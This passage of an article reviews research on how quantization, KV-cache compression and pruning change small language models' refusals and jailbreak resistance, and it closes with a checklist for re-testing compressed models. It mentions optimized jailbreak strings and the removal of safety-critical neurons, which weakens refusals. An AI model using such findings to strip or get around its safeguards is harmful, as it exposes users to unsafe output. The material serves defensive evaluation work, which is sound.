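and q is the whole number from 0 to 15 that brings ŵ closest to w. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the levels are 0.05 apart. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10, an error of −0.02. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, and the largest possible error in this group falls from 0.025 to about 0.0015.

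The file has to store m and s for each group as well as the values of q. With groups of 64 weights, this brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight, or 2.1 GB for the same model.

AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose rounded values that change the model's output less. Quantization-aware training adjusts the weights while simulating the lower precision. All of these methods aim to preserve the model's general behavior, and none is designed specifically to preserve refusals.

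### Conflicting results on quantization and safety

Researchers disagree about whether quantization makes models less safe. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) covers 66 quantized variants of four models and finds that safety can degrade with every type of method tested, and that no method is consistently best. But Wang and colleagues found slightly lower attack success rates in quantized versions of Qwen2.5. AWQ reduced them the most, by 15.9%. Yi and colleagues saw no clear weakening of safety in quantized versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

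Two studies from November 2026 help explain the disagreement. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three slightly larger models and examined the rounding errors themselves.

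| Study | Models | Quantization | Harmful prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* | Four models, 66 variants | Four methods applied after training, two during training | Four benchmarks, one with 1,067 questions | Safety can degrade |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 series | AWQ and GPTQ, 4 and 8 bits | 70 questions in 12 tests | Attack success slightly lower |
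| Abbas and colleagues | Eight models, 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters | One 4-bit and one 8-bit method | 520 direct requests | At 4 bits, harmful answers up 2.6 points on average |
| Kaya | Three models, 3 to 4 billion parameters | Several 4-bit methods, 8 bits | 562 requests and 400 jailbreaks | At 4 bits, one model less safe, one more cautious, one unchanged |

The results conflict partly because of which models were tested. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization lowered SmolLM2-1.7B's rate of refusing or deflecting direct requests by 18.5 percentage points, but changed the rate for the two Qwen2.5 models by no more than one point. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of these requests before quantization, so small losses are hard to detect in that model with such an easy test. A study that tested only Qwen2.5 could therefore miss a problem that is obvious in another model family.

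The effect of quantization also depends on bit width. In the same study, 8-bit quantization lowered the overall rate of harmful answers by about one percentage point, and none of Kaya's 8-bit versions shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. The 66 variants include methods specialized for 2 bits, where rounding is far coarser. Kaya cites an audit by Kadadekar in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in versions made with AWQ, GPTQ or 2 to 3 bits, but by no more than 3 points in versions using Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format.

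When quantization involves training, some of the loss in safety may come from that training, as it does in distillation, rather than from rounding. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* identifies two training-based techniques as less safe, and *Q-resafe* (2025) warns that the datasets used to assist quantization can introduce safety risks. This matters for phones because Apple and Google both prepare models for low precision during training, though not necessarily with these techniques.

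The studies also used different types of attack. Wang and colleagues saw the largest improvement against attacks that use the model's gradients to compute a string of text. They suggest that compression filters out the noise these attacks exploit. Rounding may also make the gradients less reliable, which would weaken the attack without necessarily making the model more likely to refuse. Kaya's jailbreak test used fixed prompts, so less reliable gradients could not have affected the result, and 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on it.

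### When compression changes the judge's errors

An imperfect judge doesn't necessarily distort a before-and-after comparison. If it catches a share q₁ of harmful answers and passes a share q₀ of harmless ones, both before and after quantization, then

measured change = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true change.

When both shares are 0.93, a true rise of 5 percentage points appears as a rise of 4.3, so the judge's errors shrink the measured change but can't reverse its direction.

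Abbas and colleagues point out that this no longer holds if quantization changes the kind of answers the model writes. Suppose 30% of the answers are harmful both before and after quantization, but the judge catches 90% of the original model's harmful answers and only 80% of the quantized model's, because they are less fluent. The measured rate then falls by 3 points, although the actual rate has not changed.

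Keyword matching is especially prone to this error. Abbas and colleagues' first detector found only a third of the refusals in a deliberately difficult sample. It did not recognize the form of apostrophe that one model family used, and it missed some refusals that came after a long preamble, outside the part of the answer it searched. With a corrected detector, the researchers measured a 4.7 percentage point drop in refusals at 4 bits. After calibrating the results with labels from two people, they put the drop at 3.6 points and found that the rate of harmful answers rose by 2.6 points, from 28.0% to 30.6%.

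The calibration assumes that people would label the same types of answer the same way at either precision, but Abbas and colleagues had too few labelled answers to check this. An error of 2.6 points in this assumption would eliminate the effect if it ran in one direction and double it if it ran in the other.

The measured size of an effect can depend heavily on the judge. According to an automatic judge, 4-bit quantization raised one model's rate of harmful answers by 6.2 points. Kaya's own labels put the rise at 19.4 points, though with an interval from 6 to 33. The automatic judge often counted answers as not harmful when they began to comply but reached the length limit before providing much.

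### The same bit width can move refusals either way

Kaya compared 4-bit versions of the models with the originals in two situations. In the first, the model continued an answer that already began with a few words of compliance. In the second, the model received a jailbreak prompt and generated the whole answer. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of requests the models fulfilled.

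| Situation | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer already started | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the changes of +6.2 and −10.3 are statistically significant. Along with Llama's apparent improvement, the 4-bit version's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak rose by 5.7 points, so it had become more cautious about that style without getting better at recognizing harm.

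To find the cause, Kaya treated the quantized weights as W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding errors. If refusals were fragile in general, any disturbance as large as E should weaken them. To test this, Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size. The average change in refusals across the six altered versions was close to zero in both models.

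Kaya then tested W + aE for several values of a. Setting a to −1, which reverses every error, also reversed the estimated effect, although neither reversed result was significant alone. The direction of the shift thus depends on the pattern of rounding errors. The effect grew almost in proportion to a. At half the usual error, Llama already fulfilled 5.8 points fewer jailbreak requests, while its ability to predict ordinary text had hardly changed.

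Two careful audits of the same model can disagree because they tested files made with different tools. Kaya's Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-3B showed no shift, while another version with the same 5 bits per weight complied with 4.1 percentage points more of the requests when the start of the answer was already written. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift but not Llama's. Any claim that 4-bit quantization is safe or unsafe for a given model should therefore name the method and software.

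A fair test of the conflict would involve quantizing the models from both sides with the same tools, at 8, 4 and 2 bits, then testing them separately on direct requests, fixed jailbreak prompts and freshly optimized attacks. People would label the answers that change. If quantized models resisted only the freshly optimized attacks, Wang and colleagues' result would reflect those attacks more than the models' refusals. If they also resisted the fixed prompts, that would be better evidence of a real gain, provided they didn't refuse more harmless requests too.

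### Quantizing a model's working memory

Developers can also quantize the key-value cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already processed. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, so compressing it is attractive on devices with little memory. The weights stay the same, so a test of the weights alone could miss the effect of quantizing the cache.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that quantizing the KV cache to 8 bits barely changes refusal rates on HarmBench, but quantizing it to 2 bits sharply reduces them. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of the requests with an uncompressed cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit one. The effect of intermediate precision varied by model. At 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell from 51.9% to 32.8%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 65.3% to 76.6%.

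In a companion paper with the same main title, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and found no bit width that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, a rise that few developers would investigate. Almost all of these models are too large to count as small language models, so the bit width at which a phone model begins to fail is uncertain.

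### Pruning and sparsity

Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers. A related approach, activation sparsity, keeps all the weights but trains the model so that many of its activations are exactly zero for any token. The device can then skip the calculations that use those activations.

Wang and colleagues compared one sparse model, MiniCPM-S-1B, with its ordinary counterpart, MiniCPM-1B. The average attack success rate was 37.6% for the sparse model and 43.8% for the ordinary one. On 70 direct requests, the sparse model gave 15 harmful answers and the ordinary one gave 16. Three attacks account for 86% of the difference in the averages. The largest contributor was the long template with an optimized string, which succeeded 28.6% of the time against the sparse model and 58.6% against the ordinary one. Three other attacks worked slightly better on the sparse model.

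Wang and colleagues suggest that sparsity, like quantization, suppresses noise that attackers exploit. But sparsity could also make a model worse at following long attack prompts, or make it harder to find an attack string that works. MiniCPM-S-1B became sparse during pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a developer pruned a finished chat model.

According to *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), several studies found that removing 1 to 5% of a model's neurons, chosen because they mattered for safety, can substantially weaken its safety with little effect on general ability. A developer pruning a model to make it smaller would instead remove the parts that contribute least to its output on some sample text. If that text contains no harmful requests, the neurons needed for refusals might seem to contribute little, but that doesn't mean ordinary pruning would remove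 many of them.

*Addition by Subtraction* proposes using pruning to make safety less fragile. Its method gradually removes the neurons that refusals depend on and fine-tunes the model to refuse again, so that the behavior spreads across more of the network. A model treated this way might also retain its refusals better under ordinary pruning. Researchers could test this by applying ordinary pruning to treated and untreated copies of the same small model and comparing their refusals at each pruning level.

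### What to test again after compression

A developer should test the exact file users will receive, in the software that will run it, against the original model. Kaya recommends this for every 4-bit version because neither the number of bits nor the loss of general ability predicted which ones would change. 8 bits is the safer choice where memory allows.

Both models should answer the same prompts, so that the developer can count the answers that changed. If b prompts get a harmful answer only after compression, c only before, and there are n prompts in all, then

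change in the rate = (b − c) / n,

with a 95% margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

For Llama-3.2-3B on Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, b was 13 and c was 54, a change of −10.3 percentage points with a margin of 3.9 points. With 70 prompts and the same proportions, the margin would be about 9 points, so even this large a change would be barely distinguishable from chance.

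A single changed answer is weak evidence that quantization has changed a model's overall safety. In Kaya's first test, 8-bit quantization changed the judge's label for 3 to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. With one 8-bit method, the answer to a prompt can also depend on which other prompts the computer processes in the same batch. When Abbas and colleagues shuffled the order of the prompts, only 4% of SmolLM2-1.7B's 8-bit answers stayed the same, compared with 92% at 16 bits. Developers should therefore keep the batches fixed, or process prompts one at a time as a phone would.

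The tests should include:

- direct requests and fixed jailbreak prompts, in each language the app supports
- harmless requests, including some that look harmful
- long conversations, with the cache compressed as it will be in the app
- the app's real prompt format, especially after distillation
- any guard model that the developer has also compressed

Evaluators can easily leave harmless requests out of safety tests because the average over-refusal rate may barely change. Across the eight models that Abbas and colleagues tested, the average went from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

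People should read the answers whose labels changed, because these answers determine the result and a judge's errors on them do the most harm. If the compressed model is clearly less safe, trying another quantization method takes less compute than retraining, and Kaya's results suggest that it may be enough. The developer should then confirm the choice on new prompts. On the first 200 jailbreak prompts, Kaya saw a shift in Qwen3-4B about as large as Llama's, but on 400 new prompts it shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant.
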